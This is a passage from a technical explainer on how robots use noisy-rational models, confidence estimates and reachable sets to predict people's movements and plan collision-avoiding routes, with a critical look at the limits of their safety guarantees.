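This calculation is practical when the unknowns have a limited number of possible values. In Lu and colleagues' example of a shopper in a grocery store, the possible goals are the locations of the items, and β has three possible values. They start with equal belief in every combination of goal and β, and store the logarithms of the probabilities because multiplying many small numbers soon exceeds a computer's precision. Keeping the full joint belief lets each goal have its own distribution over β, so the same walk can look purposeful under one goal and erratic under another.

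For an unknown that can take too many values, such as a continuous walking speed, Fisac and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The robot keeps a single running estimate θ̄ of the other parameters and updates only β, as if that estimate were correct:

b′(β) ∝ P(u | x; β,θ̄) b(β)

The quadcopter does this with the person's walking speed, which it estimates by averaging recent measurements. The shortcut ignores any uncertainty in the estimate. If θ̄ were a best guess at the goal, and that guess were still "east", a purposeful step north would sharply reduce the robot's confidence in its model, as it did when east was the only goal. The robot can at least treat falling confidence as a signal to re-estimate the other parameters.

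### What a low β cannot tell the robot

A low β shows that the model explains the person's movements badly, but not why. The person might be heading somewhere not on the robot's list, avoiding an obstacle the robot can't see, or wandering while talking on the phone. In the example with one goal, a step north leaves the robot with the same belief in all three cases (0.57, 0.43 and almost zero).

Ideally, the robot would respond to each person differently. Someone with an unknown goal may be very predictable, and the best response would be to add that goal to the list. Someone walking around a coffee spill still has the same goal and will probably turn back towards it within a few steps. The robot should expect movement in almost any direction only from the person on the phone. Lowering β makes the robot treat everyone like this last person. That mistake is usually safe for collision avoidance,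 but it makes the robot give up more space than it needs to.

Watching for longer can help the robot tell a detour from an unknown goal. After a detour around a spill, the person's steps fit the original goal again and β rises again, but β can stay low if the person is heading for a goal the robot doesn't know about. A persistently low β could also come from a flaw in the noisy-rational formula, for example if the person plans only a few steps ahead.

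The model can also be wrong when β is high. If the robot knows of a goal 5 metres east and the person is walking to a door 3 metres beyond it that the robot doesn't know about, every step fits the model until the person walks past the known goal. The robot can detect a missing goal only once the person acts differently from how they would act for any goal on its list.

### Robot arms that people correct by hand

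The same idea applies when a person teaches the robot. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues study a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. Instead of a list of destinations, the robot has a list of things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot tries to infer how much weight the person gives to each.

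A person demonstrates a whole movement of the arm, so the model scores whole movements, as the route formula of Ziebart and colleagues does. The robot considers 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, spaced logarithmically from 0.01 to 100. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights because values of β can be compared only on a common reward scale.

They asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand in four tests:

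- **Avoid the laptop.** The robot had this aim on its list. For 10 of the 12 demonstrations, it inferred the right weights with a high β. When it combined all 12, the most likely β fell from about 100 to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
- **Keep the cup away from your own body.** The robot had no notion of distance from the person. Its belief spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, as it should.
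- **The same aim from a different starting position.** Some people's movements now happened to avoid the laptop as well. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
- **Keep the cup close to the table.** This aim was on the list, but the robot's ideal movement drops to the table at once and stays just above it. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which looked like noise. The robot could not clearly identify the aim from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12.

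The last two tests show that β can mislead in both directions. It was high for an aim the robot did not know, and a known aim looked like noise because the designer's formula for "close to the table" differed from what people naturally do. More varied demonstrations reduced both problems. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a longer list of possible aims will need more such demonstrations, because a single movement will nearly always fit some aim on the list.

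### Deciding whether to learn from a push

People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to respond almost immediately, which rules out updating a full joint belief. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot looks at what the push u changed, for example the cup's height above the table, and finds the gentlest push u\* that would have produced the same change. The estimate is

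β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of components in a push and λ is the cost of effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down and the cup moves closer to the table, u and u\* are nearly equal and β̂ is large. If someone twists the arm to level the cup and this also happens to lower it, the push was an inefficient way of lowering it and β̂ is small.

A threshold for "small" has to come from data. In a separate session, 12 other people pushed the robot to correct its motion toward an aim the researchers had assigned, so the researchers knew which pushes concerned something on the robot's list. Those pushes had significantly higher values of β̂ than the rest. The robot uses these records to compute the probability that a new push concerns something on its list, and it changes its weights more when that probability is higher.

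In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns fully from every push. The two performed about equally well when people corrected something on the robot's list. When people corrected something else, such as the cup's tilt when the robot knew only about its height, the new method came significantly closer to the desired movement. Participants also reported less often that the robot had learned things they had not meant to teach it. They did not find the new method significantly better at completing the task, which is understandable because the robot still had no way of learning to keep the cup level.

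A robot arm with low confidence in its model of a person can ignore a push from them, or stop and ask what they want. A robot crossing a room instead has to widen its predictions of where the person might move, because it cannot ignore someone in its way.

### Goal inference in shared control

Goal inference is also useful in shared control, also called shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot and the robot helps. For example, someone with a motor impairment might move a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and takes over part of the movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a noisy-rational model to infer the goal. A joystick command has a high value if it brings the arm closer to the object with little effort, and each command updates the robot's belief about which object the person wants. The robot takes more control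 only when its belief in one object exceeds 60% and the arm is fairly close to that object.

The person cannot see what the robot has inferred about their goal, and its motion may not reveal it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest paths to them look alike. Liu and colleagues therefore make the robot choose movements that would be likely if the person wanted the inferred object and unlikely if they wanted another one. The formula the robot uses to infer the person's goal is applied in the opposite direction, so that the person can infer the robot's belief from its motion.

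In a simulation with 20 participants, people recognised halfway through that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance and 96% with a moderate amount of this clearer motion. With a real robot arm and 15 participants, the clearer motion reduced joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong, but they point out that the more assertive motion could make such an error harder for the person to override.

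Another approach is to make the goals easier to tell apart. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) arranges the objects on a table so that the person's first movements reveal which one they want. The robot commits to an object once that object's probability passes a threshold. This works well if the person wants one of the listed objects. If they want something else, the probabilities of the listed objects still add up to 1, so one of them can pass the threshold anyway. In the example of the walker heading south, a robot with β fixed at 1 and a threshold of 85% would have committed to the eastern goal after three steps.

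*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the list of goals change during the task. A language model proposes new goals based on a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected. After the person opens the oven, for instance, it might propose putting food inside. The robot compares the person's joystick commands with the movement each goal would require and updates each goal's probability by Bayes' rule. If the commands match none of the goals, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering with this system than with earlier methods of shared control.

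## How does uncertainty about actions become a prediction of where the person will be?

The robot's belief about β and the person's goal gives it probabilities for the person's next action. A robot that needs several seconds to cross a room also has to know where the person may be throughout that time. It can use these probabilities to compute, one step at a time, how likely the person is to be at each place at each future moment. This is called an occupancy prediction. Alternatively, it can keep only the actions that are likely enough and find every position they could lead to. These positions form a forward reachable set.

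### Pushing probabilities forward

Both methods need a motion model, a rule for where each action takes the person. For the walker, the new position is the old position plus the step. Let Pₖ(x) be the probability that the person is at x after k steps. For a given β and goal g, Fisac and colleagues compute the next map from the current one:

Pₖ₊₁(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x,u) P(u | x; β,g) Pₖ(x)

The sum runs over every position x and action u. The first factor is the motion model, which is 1 if action u leads from x to x′ and 0 otherwise. The second is the noisy-rational formula, and the third is the result of the previous round. The robot starts with a probability of 1 at the person's current position.

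With eight headings, a goal 5 metres east and β = 1, the walker can reach the point one metre east and one metre north of its start in two steps by two routes. It can step east, with a probability of 28.1%, and then north, with a probability of 9.3%, so that route has a probability of 2.6%. The probability of going north and then east is 9.4% × 27.4%, also 2.6%. The probability of the position is the sum, 5.2%.

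The robot keeps the calculation manageable by adding up the probabilities of routes that meet at the same place. It then only has to update the probability of each position, rather than list all of the roughly 780 billion six-step sequences that are possible with 96 actions.

When β or the goal is uncertain, the robot runs the recursion separately for each combination of β and goal, then averages the finished maps, weighted by its belief. Averaging the action probabilities at every step would give a different answer. In the earlier example, with β = 10 and two equally likely goals 5 metres east and 5 metres west, someone with a fixed goal will almost certainly be about 2 metres from the start after two steps. If the robot averages at every step, it assigns about a 44% probability to the person being back at the start, because the calculation treats them as picking a new goal after each step.

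### Pushing a set of actions forward

An occupancy prediction depends on the exact probability of every action, and errors in these probabilities carry over from one step to the next. Bansal and colleagues instead use their cut-off ε to discard unlikely actions at each step. The forward reachable set then contains every position the person could reach using only the actions that were kept.

With ε at zero, the set is the person's full reachable circle. A higher ε trims the circle in directions that are unlikely under the model. The actions that remain can change with position. In the example with eight headings, β = 1 and ε = 0.05, south-west has a probability of 4.9% at the start, just below the cut-off, but 5.6% after a step north, because the goal then lies slightly to the south.

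For continuous movement, Bansal and colleagues compute the set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It uses a function V(τ,x) that is zero or negative at positions the person could occupy at time τ, and positive everywhere else. The function obeys the equation

∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(x,u) = 0

where f(x,u) is the velocity that action u produces, and the maximum is over the actions that pass the cut-off. The equation moves the edge of the set outwards as fast as any of these actions could carry the person. If the person can walk in every direction at speed v, the solution is V = |x| − vτ, which is zero on a circle of radius vτ.

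### Including the belief in the state

The actions that pass the cut-off depend on what the robot believes about the person's goal, and this belief will change as the person moves. Bansal and colleagues therefore predict the two together. With two possible goals, the joint state consists of the person's two coordinates and the probability p of the first goal. The person's actions change all three numbers. The belief changes at the rate

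dp/dt = γ(p⁺ − p) + k(p)

where p⁺ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the current action, γ is the number of observations per second, and k(p) allows for people who change their minds.

In the example with goals to the east and west, the probabilities of stepping in either direction are above the cut-off of 0.05 at the start. Once the person steps east, the robot is practically certain that they are heading for the eastern goal, so the probability of a step back west falls below the cut-off. If the robot kept its original belief for all future steps, the probability of a step west would stay at about 47%, and the set would include a person pacing back and forth. Bajcsy likewise points out that pruning with the original belief treats the person as choosing a goal again at every step.

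Tracking the belief adds a dimension to the calculation for every goal after the first, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method suits problems with few goals. Bajcsy found that it took less computation than a full occupancy prediction when the goal could change on the way, because the full prediction had to consider every sequence of goals and became impractical beyond 1.8 seconds. But a predictor can avoid listing the sequences by carrying forward the joint probability of position and current goal, so the method's advantage is smaller than it appears.

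### Protection against a wrong prior

Suppose β is 10 and the person is walking to a goal 5 metres north, but the robot is initially 90% confident that the goal is 5 metres east. The true probability of a step north is 94.3%. The robot estimates it at 9.4%, and this error carries over into an occupancy prediction. However, both probabilities are above a cut-off of 5%, so the forward reachable set includes the step north in either case.

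The protection is limited, because if the robot were 99% sure of the eastern goal, it would give the step north a probability of only 0.9%, and the set would leave that step out.

Bansal and colleagues' general condition is that every action with a probability of at least ε under the person's true behaviour must also have a probability of at least ε under the robot's belief. The set is then sure to contain any position the person reaches through such actions. If the condition holds at every step of the path, the robot never prunes any of these actions, so the set keeps the position they lead to. However, Bansal and colleagues require the condition only for the robot's initial belief, and they do not give a proof.

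A robot cannot check this condition while it is running, because it doesn't know the person's true behaviour. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person who does something unlikely even for them, such as turning back for a forgotten bag.

### A person walking between two goals

The method can also help when the true goal is missing from the robot's list. In Bansal and colleagues' main example, the list has two goals, and the person walks straight ahead to a third, midway between them.

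Suppose the known goals are far away and lie 45 degrees to either side, which is one standard deviation of the model's Gaussian headings. Straight ahead is then the most likely heading for the next step, but an occupancy prediction gives little probability to someone who keeps walking that way, because it models each step's deviation as a new random error, and such errors tend to cancel out. Compared with the predicted position of a person heading for either goal, the straight walker is about 1.2 standard deviations to the side after one step and 3.6 after nine. The reachable set still contains the whole straight path, because it is computed without multiplying probabilities across steps, and straight ahead passes the cut-off at each step.

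Bansal and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with a person walking towards it. The occupancy prediction was that the person would turn towards one of the known goals, and the robot's plan led to a collision. With the restricted set, the robot changed course early and passed safely. Bajcsy reports that when the robot planned for everything the person could physically do, the only route it could find led out of the test area.

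Bajcsy also compared the methods on simulated walkers. The restricted set took up about 45% of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much space as the occupancy prediction, but it contained the walker's future path more reliably. The difference grew as the walkers strayed further from the model, either towards goals missing from the robot's list or around obstacles the robot did not know about. There were only seven cases of each kind, and the walkers followed simple rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the set would contain a real person.

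### How long does the robot need to recognise the true behaviour?

Because the joint state includes the belief, the same calculation can show how quickly the robot could learn. Bansal and colleagues consider a person who either walks straight ahead, with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees, or moves in random directions. The robot starts with a 10% belief that the person is walking straight. They ask how long this belief takes to reach 90% if the person is walking straight. Reaching 90% requires the odds to rise 81-fold.

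The answer ranges from 3.2 seconds, for a person who walks perfectly straight, to 11.2 seconds, for one who keeps to headings 15 degrees off, the least likely that the cut-off allows. Until the longest time has passed, the robot should guard against both kinds of behaviour. In 11.2 seconds, a person moving at 1 metre per second could cross the 3.66-metre room from the first example three times.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) extends this analysis to other learning methods and uses it for planning. In its driving example, a robot car wants to turn left at a junction while an oncoming car may go straight or turn. The robot car guards against both possibilities at first, then commits to a plan based on the one it infers. If it commits too early, that inference may still be wrong.

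In the simulations, the robot car either committed after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb, or waited for the longest time it could need to become 90% sure. The table gives averages over the simulated runs, and a negative gap means the cars collided.

| Plan | Starting belief | Smallest gap between cars | Distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | Any | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
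| Commit after 0.33 s | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| | Even | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Commit after the longest learning time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| | Even | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
| | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

Waiting kept the average gap above half a metre even when the starting belief was wrong, and the car still got further than when it guarded against both possibilities throughout. However, the standard deviations were larger than the average gaps, so a positive average does not show that every run avoided a collision. The "longest" time also assumes that the other driver uses only steering actions with a probability of at least 27%. If the driver does something less likely, the robot car could remain uncertain for longer.

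The bookstore example from the previous section comes from the same analysis. The robot observes the person every 0.45 seconds, so its shortest detection times of 0.9 to 2.72 seconds equal two to six observations. Someone in the open space near the door can walk away from it, which reveals that they are not heading there. In a cramped corner, every move that avoids the shelves fits both the robot's model and the alternative. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more cautious around people in tight spaces.

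The robot's starting belief also affects how quickly it learns. In another example, a robot learns how much a person cares about reaching a goal and how much about avoiding obstacles. If it starts by assuming that people mostly avoid obstacles, it needs at least 4.7 seconds to learn that someone mainly wants to reach the goal. If its starting belief leans towards goal-seeking, it can learn any of the other preferences in under 2.2 seconds, provided the person's movements are as informative as possible.

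### Coverage of a step and coverage of a path

A set that contains each action with high probability can be much less likely to contain every action in a path. At β = 1 and a cut-off of 0.05, the five headings that remain contain the walker's next step 86.4% of the time. If coverage were the same at every step, the probability that all six steps of a path use headings in the set would be 0.864⁶, or about 42%. This figure is rough because coverage changes with position; one metre north of the start, for example, it is 92%.

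The reachable set can contain the person's position even when the cut-off excluded one of their actions. A walker who takes an excluded step west and then a step east returns to the start, which is in the set because a step north followed by a step south also leads there, and the cut-off keeps both of those steps. The 42% is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the whole path. After the step west, though, this walker was briefly outside the set, where a robot could have been.

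For all six actions to stay in the set 95% of the time, each step needs about 99.1% coverage. At β = 1, leaving out even west alone reduces coverage per step to 96.2%, so the robot has to keep all eight headings and guard against the full reachable set. At β = 10, three headings give 99.997% coverage per step and 99.98% over all six steps. The robot can therefore use a smaller forward reachable set over several steps only when there is good reason to trust its model.

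If a robot predicts an occupancy region for each of six moments, and each region has a 95% probability of containing the person, the probability that the person stays within the regions throughout is between 70% and 95%. It would be 74% if misses at different moments were independent, but Fisac and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. Someone who is outside the region at one moment will probably still be near the same place at the next, so misses tend to occur at consecutive moments. Likewise, chance constraints, the limits on collision risk that a planner works with, are weaker when they apply to each moment than when the same limit applies to the whole route.

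### Computing the prediction in time

A prediction is useful only if it arrives before the person has moved far. Lu and colleagues give the example of a person walking at 1.42 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre per second. During a delay of a tenth of a second, they move 24 centimetres closer together.

Predictions on a grid are hard to compute in real time. In a simulation with ten pedestrians, predicting 2 seconds ahead took Bajcsy about 0.15 seconds per person, using cells 25 centimetres wide. Taherahmadi (2022) points out in *Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction* that someone walking fast is more likely to be heading for a distant goal, so the robot should track speed and heading as well as position. But on a grid of 80,000 cells, distinguishing 20 headings and 10 speeds would produce 16 million combinations to consider.

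Taherahmadi replaced the grid with 200 random samples of the person's future state. On artificial paths, the average error when predicting 0.6 seconds ahead was 0.85 metres along one axis, compared with 1.52 metres for an earlier grid method that assumed a constant speed. At 0.2 seconds, the sampling method did worse than the grid method (0.38 metres against 0.28). The paths came from Taherahmadi's own model of walking, so the comparison favours the new method.

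Lu and colleagues use far more samples and run them in parallel on a graphics processor, a chip that can carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Place 8,192 copies of the person, called particles, at the person's current position.
2. Draw a goal and a value of β for each particle from the robot's current belief.
3. Draw an action for each particle from the noisy-rational formula, and move the particle accordingly.
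4. Blur the particles' positions slightly and count how many fall in each cell of a grid, which gives the occupancy prediction for that moment.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each later moment.

Each particle keeps its goal and β throughout, which avoids the mistake of letting the person choose a new goal at every step. The particles can also spread out in any shape, for example into separate groups that head for different doors.

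The table shows how long a prediction for one person took, with five values of β, ten goals and 96 actions. "Compiled" means the software first translated the program into efficient machine instructions.

| | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

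Each prediction takes 0.008 seconds, so the robot can make about 125 per second. This is 300 times as fast as the uncompiled version on an ordinary processor, but only about 29 times as fast as the compiled one. Without compilation, the program ran more slowly on the graphics processor than on the ordinary one.

Random samples are least accurate for small probabilities. A cell with a probability of 1% receives about 82 of the 8,192 particles, give or take 9, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A cell with a probability of 0.01% receives none 44% of the time. The blurring fills some of these gaps, but a robot that must guard against very rare movements would need more particles. With Taherahmadi's 200 samples, even a cell with a probability of 1% would be empty 13% of the time.

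### Trials with up to five people

Lu and colleagues tested the predictions on a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. People walked between randomly assigned goals, and the robot did not know which goal each person had. A fixed camera tracked everyone's position, and the robot predicted 3 seconds ahead.

With five people and 21 possible goals, the system updated its predictions 11 times per second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight goals and a planner that reacted faster, the system updated them 45 times per second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. Both update rates are well below 125 per second because the system had to predict each person's movements in turn, and either draw the predictions on a screen or share the graphics processor with the planner.

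The robot was too cautious until Lu and colleagues practically ruled out fast movements for people standing still. This caution is unsurprising because, in 3 seconds at 1.42 metres per second, a person could reach any point in a circle of 57 square metres, and the whole room measures only 52. Lu and colleagues also reset the robot's belief about a person's goal and β whenever that person left a goal. The trials therefore show how the model performs with these adjustments, and a different room might need different ones.

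The system's method of combining predictions for several people has the opposite effect. For each cell, it used the highest probability for any one person. If two people each have a 10% chance of being in a cell, this method gives 10%, although the chance that at least one of them is there is 19% if they move independently. The error grows with the number of people.

The robot had some near-misses with people. Lu and colleagues do not report how many, and they did not run the same trials with another prediction method, so the results show that the system can run fast enough in a crowded room but not how safe it is. They attribute the near-misses to errors in tracking people's positions and to mismatches between the model and what people did. They suggest adding a safety margin for the robot's own tracking error, the distance by which it strays from its planned path. Some predictions were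 also physically impossible because the action values ignored obstacles, so the modelled person could walk through them. People often changed course in response to the robot, which the model cannot predict because its action values do not depend on the robot's position.

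## How does a robot plan around the predictions, and what does its safety guarantee say?

Once the robot has an occupancy prediction, it still has to choose a route. Fisac and colleagues have it look for the cheapest route to its goal whose risk of collision stays within a limit:

minimise Σ c(r,v), subject to P(collision at any moment on the route) ≤ p

Here r is the robot's planned position, v is its planned velocity, and the sum runs over the time steps of the route. For the quadcopter, the cost c of a step is the distance flown plus a fixed penalty for the time it takes. The collision threshold is p, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%.

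Whoever designs or operates the robot chooses the threshold. A threshold of zero would put the person's whole reachable set off limits again, while a higher one leaves more routes open but increases the risk.

The planner doesn't have to compute an uncertainty interval first. If the robot stays clear of a set that contains the person with 99% probability at some moment, its risk at that moment is at most 1%. But the robot can also enter such a set and still meet the risk threshold, as long as the person is unlikely enough to be in the small area the robot would occupy.

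### How far the robot can stray from its plan

To plan quickly, the robot uses a simplified model of itself in which it can change velocity instantly. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and air currents push it around, so it never follows the plan exactly. Fisac and colleagues use FaSTrack (short for "Fast and Safe Tracking") to compute a safety margin large enough for the worst-case deviation from the plan, whereas designers often choose the margin by rule of thumb.

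FaSTrack treats the problem as a pursuit game in which the quadcopter follows its planned position under the worst conditions. The planned position moves in whatever way is hardest to follow within its speed limit, and the wind blows in the worst direction. Solving this game gives the largest possible gap between the quadcopter and its planned position, called the tracking error bound, and a controller that keeps the quadcopter within that bound. The solution uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the same method that Bansal and colleagues use to predict where a person could go. The computer solves the game before the flight, so the controller only has to look up the right tilt and thrust in a table during the flight.

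*Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy* (Fridovich-Keil, 2020) gives typical limits for a small quadcopter. It can tilt by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), which accelerates it sideways at 0.98 metres per second squared. The planned position moves at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, and disturbances such as wind can add another 0.25. In the worst case, the quadcopter has to follow a target moving at s = 0.5 metres per second.

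The worst case is a sudden reversal by the target. Their relative speed is then 2s, or 1 metre per second, and the quadcopter has to change its velocity by that amount at its maximum acceleration a. While it does so, their relative position shifts by (2s)²/(2a), or 51 centimetres. The controller can split this shift evenly by flying 25 centimetres behind the target, so that after reversing, the target passes the quadcopter and ends up 25 centimetres away on the other side. The bound is therefore s²/a, or about 25 centimetres in each direction. Without wind, s would be 0.25 metres per second and the bound only 6 centimetres, because halving the speed cuts the bound to a quarter.

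In a comparison by Fridovich-Keil, a quadcopter with a standard controller left the bound and hit an obstacle, while one with a FaSTrack-type controller stayed inside. A real quadcopter also stayed well within its computed bound as it flew around obstacles in a laboratory. That flight used a neural network to approximate the game's solution, so the strict guarantee did not apply.

These approximations are useful because the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot. For a simple vehicle with four variables, one exact calculation took three days. The basic quadcopter model has six variables, but they split into three independent pairs, one for each direction of movement, and each pair is easy to solve.

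### Rejecting risky positions

The planner enlarges the area the robot has to keep clear by the tracking error bound. The quadcopter must stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person. If it can be up to 25 centimetres from its planned position in each direction, a collision is possible whenever the person is within a square about 81 centimetres wide centred on that position, which has about seven times the area of the original square.

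The planner then checks each position it considers:

1. Take the planned position and the moment at which the robot would be there.
2. Place the enlarged square around that position.
3. Add up the predicted probability that the person is inside the square at that moment.
4. Reject the position if the total is above 1%.

The search builds routes as a branching tree of positions and times, so rejecting one position also removes every route that continues from it. The robot repeats the search as new predictions arrive.

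In the example of the walker with eight headings and a goal 5 metres east, the robot initially assigns equal probability to β values of 0.05, 1 and 10. It plans to be one metre north of the person's current position after the person's next step, and only a step north would bring the person into the enlarged square. The table shows how the predicted risk depends on what the robot has observed so far.

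| Steps seen so far | Risk at the planned position | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | Reject |
| One step east | 3.1% | Reject |
| Two steps east | 0.95% | Accept |
| One step north | 10.4% | Reject |

After the person takes two steps straight ahead, the robot's confidence in its model is high enough for it to pass one metre away from them. If the person first steps north instead, the robot has to stay further away.

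### The risk of a whole route

The original problem limits the risk of the whole route, but the planner checks one moment at a time. An exact answer would require the probability of every walk the person might take, which is too slow to compute during a flight. Fisac and colleagues therefore use the risk at the most dangerous moment in place of the risk of the whole route:

P(collision at any moment) ≈ max P(collision at moment τ)

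The right side can never be larger than the left, because the probability that the robot and the person collide at some point is at least the probability that they collide at the most dangerous moment. The approximation is therefore a lower bound on the collision probability, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that it is optimistic.

Suppose that two routes each have ten moments with a 1% risk of collision. The planner accepts both, but their total risks can differ. If the robot hovers in a corner that the person is unlikely to enter but would stay in if they did, the same walks could cause a collision at all ten moments, and the total risk would be 1%. If the robot crosses ten of the person's possible paths one after another, different walks could cause the collision at each moment, and the total would be 10%.

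Treating the ten moments as independent would give 9.6%. Independence is as unrealistic here as it was for the occupancy regions, and Bajcsy explains that assuming it can make the estimate far too pessimistic. If the designer divides the same route into more, shorter steps, the calculation multiplies more probabilities together, and the computed risk approaches 100% even though the real risk has not changed.

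Bajcsy also points out an error that overstates the risk. The risk at each moment is calculated as if the quadcopter could be anywhere within its tracking error bound, but it is in only one place, often close to the plan. Bajcsy therefore calls the result "a tight lower bound of an upper bound". The two errors partly offset each other but are not guaranteed to cancel, so the 1% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a route's risk.

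A designer who needs to cap the risk of the whole route can divide the threshold among the moments. With ten moments and a limit of 0.1% at each, the total risk cannot exceed 1% if the predictions are right. But the robot must then rely on much smaller probabilities, which are harder to predict accurately. Another option is to simulate complete walks, as Lu and colleagues do with their particles, and count how many meet the robot at least once.

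### Does replanning make up for the optimism?

Fisac and colleagues reply that the robot does not have to carry out a plan just because it looked safe at first. It keeps updating its predictions, so it should notice a growing risk and change course before a collision.

Replanning is a good reason to think that the real risk is often lower than the sum of the risks at all moments. Suppose a planned position two seconds ahead has a 1% risk of collision. A second later, the person will usually have moved in another direction and the risk will be close to zero. If they have moved towards that position, the predicted risk will rise above the threshold and the robot will look for another route. The robot faces the full risk only if it cannot get out of the way in time.

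This quadcopter can have difficulty getting out of a person's way. With the 81-centimetre square from the example, a quadcopter directly in someone's path has to move about 40 centimetres sideways to clear it. At 0.25 metres per second this takes 1.6 seconds, in which the person walks 1.6 metres. The robot also needs time to detect that the person is not behaving as expected. In the bookstore example, this took at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds.

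The argument therefore depends on the robot having a safe alternative whenever it needs one, which Fisac and colleagues do not prove. Bajcsy lists this among the method's limitations, noting that even a strong guarantee for one plan would not ensure that later plans are safe.

Robots that move among fixed obstacles can have such a guarantee. Fridovich-Keil describes a planner for a vehicle that explores an unknown area at constant speed and cannot turn sharply. An ordinary planner may steer the vehicle into a narrow dead end, where it crashes. Fridovich-Keil's planner only follows routes from which the vehicle can still reach the goal or return safely to its starting point. This approach is harder to use around people, because someone may be blocking the way back when the robot needs to return.

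Replanning also means that the 1% does not limit the risk over a whole day, because each new plan may include moments with a risk of up to 1%. A robot that spends most of its time far from people will rarely come close to 1%, but one that works in a busy corridor could come close many times an hour.

### The guarantee depends on the model of the person

The tracking error bound holds for any plan, as long as the wind and the quadcopter stay within the assumed limits. The 1% figure also depends on how accurately the noisy-rational model predicts people's movements. If the model gives a 0.1% probability to a movement that people often make, the robot may plan a path that crosses theirs.

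Once the person starts to move unexpectedly, adjusting β reduces this problem by spreading out the predictions. Bajcsy shows that as the threshold approaches zero, the area the robot avoids grows into the full forward reachable set. A plan that keeps the robot and its tracking error bound outside that set is safe whatever the person does, but at a threshold of 1% the robot avoids only part of the set. Bajcsy therefore concludes that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate.

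The part it avoids also shrinks as the robot looks further ahead. Suppose a person in a large open space is equally likely to be anywhere they could have walked to at 1 metre per second. After two seconds, the probability that they are inside a given 81-centimetre square within reach is about 5%, so the planner rejects any position there. After 4.6 seconds, the probability is below 1%, and the planner accepts every position. The probability falls because the person could be anywhere in a much larger area, although being near them is no safer than before.

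A robot that replans often is less exposed to this effect because it soon checks the same positions again over a shorter time. Bajcsy suggests choosing the threshold based on the time between plans, since a robot that goes longer between plans needs a lower threshold to cover the same share of the reachable set.

Descriptions of the guarantee became more cautious over time. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues wrote that the robot's routes would be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (by Bajcsy, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues), added "to a good approximation". The later wording is more accurate because the method approximates the risk of each route and relies on a model of the person.

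### Trials with recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a quadcopter. Each person walked once in each of three settings:

- **Complete model.** The person walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about.
- **Unknown spill.** The goal was the same, but the person had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about.
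- **Unknown goal.** The person walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which was not on the robot's list.

They compared a robot that adapted β with one that kept it at 0.05 and one that kept it at 10. For each run they measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to reach its own goal.

| Setting | Smallest distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
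| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unknown spill | Largest with adaptive β | Shortest with adaptive β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

Adapting β improved safety in only one of the three settings. In that setting, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. When the person walked to an unknown goal, adapting saved time but did not increase the robot's distance from the person. When the model was complete, adapting made no clear difference, so the robot lost nothing by starting out unsure of its model.

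Surprisingly, the robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people who avoided the spill, even though it had the least confidence in its predictions. Part of the reason may be that a low β can leave the robot unprepared for someone who walks straight. At β = 0.05, the model predicts that the person will change direction almost at random, so it gives them only a 0.2% chance of taking three steps straight towards the goal. A robot with this setting could plan to be where someone who keeps walking straight will be three seconds later and still meet the 1% threshold. After observing a few straight steps, the adaptive robot would predict that the person will keep going.

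Both fixed values in the comparison are extreme, so the trials do not show whether adapting β is better than fixing it at a moderate value, such as 1.

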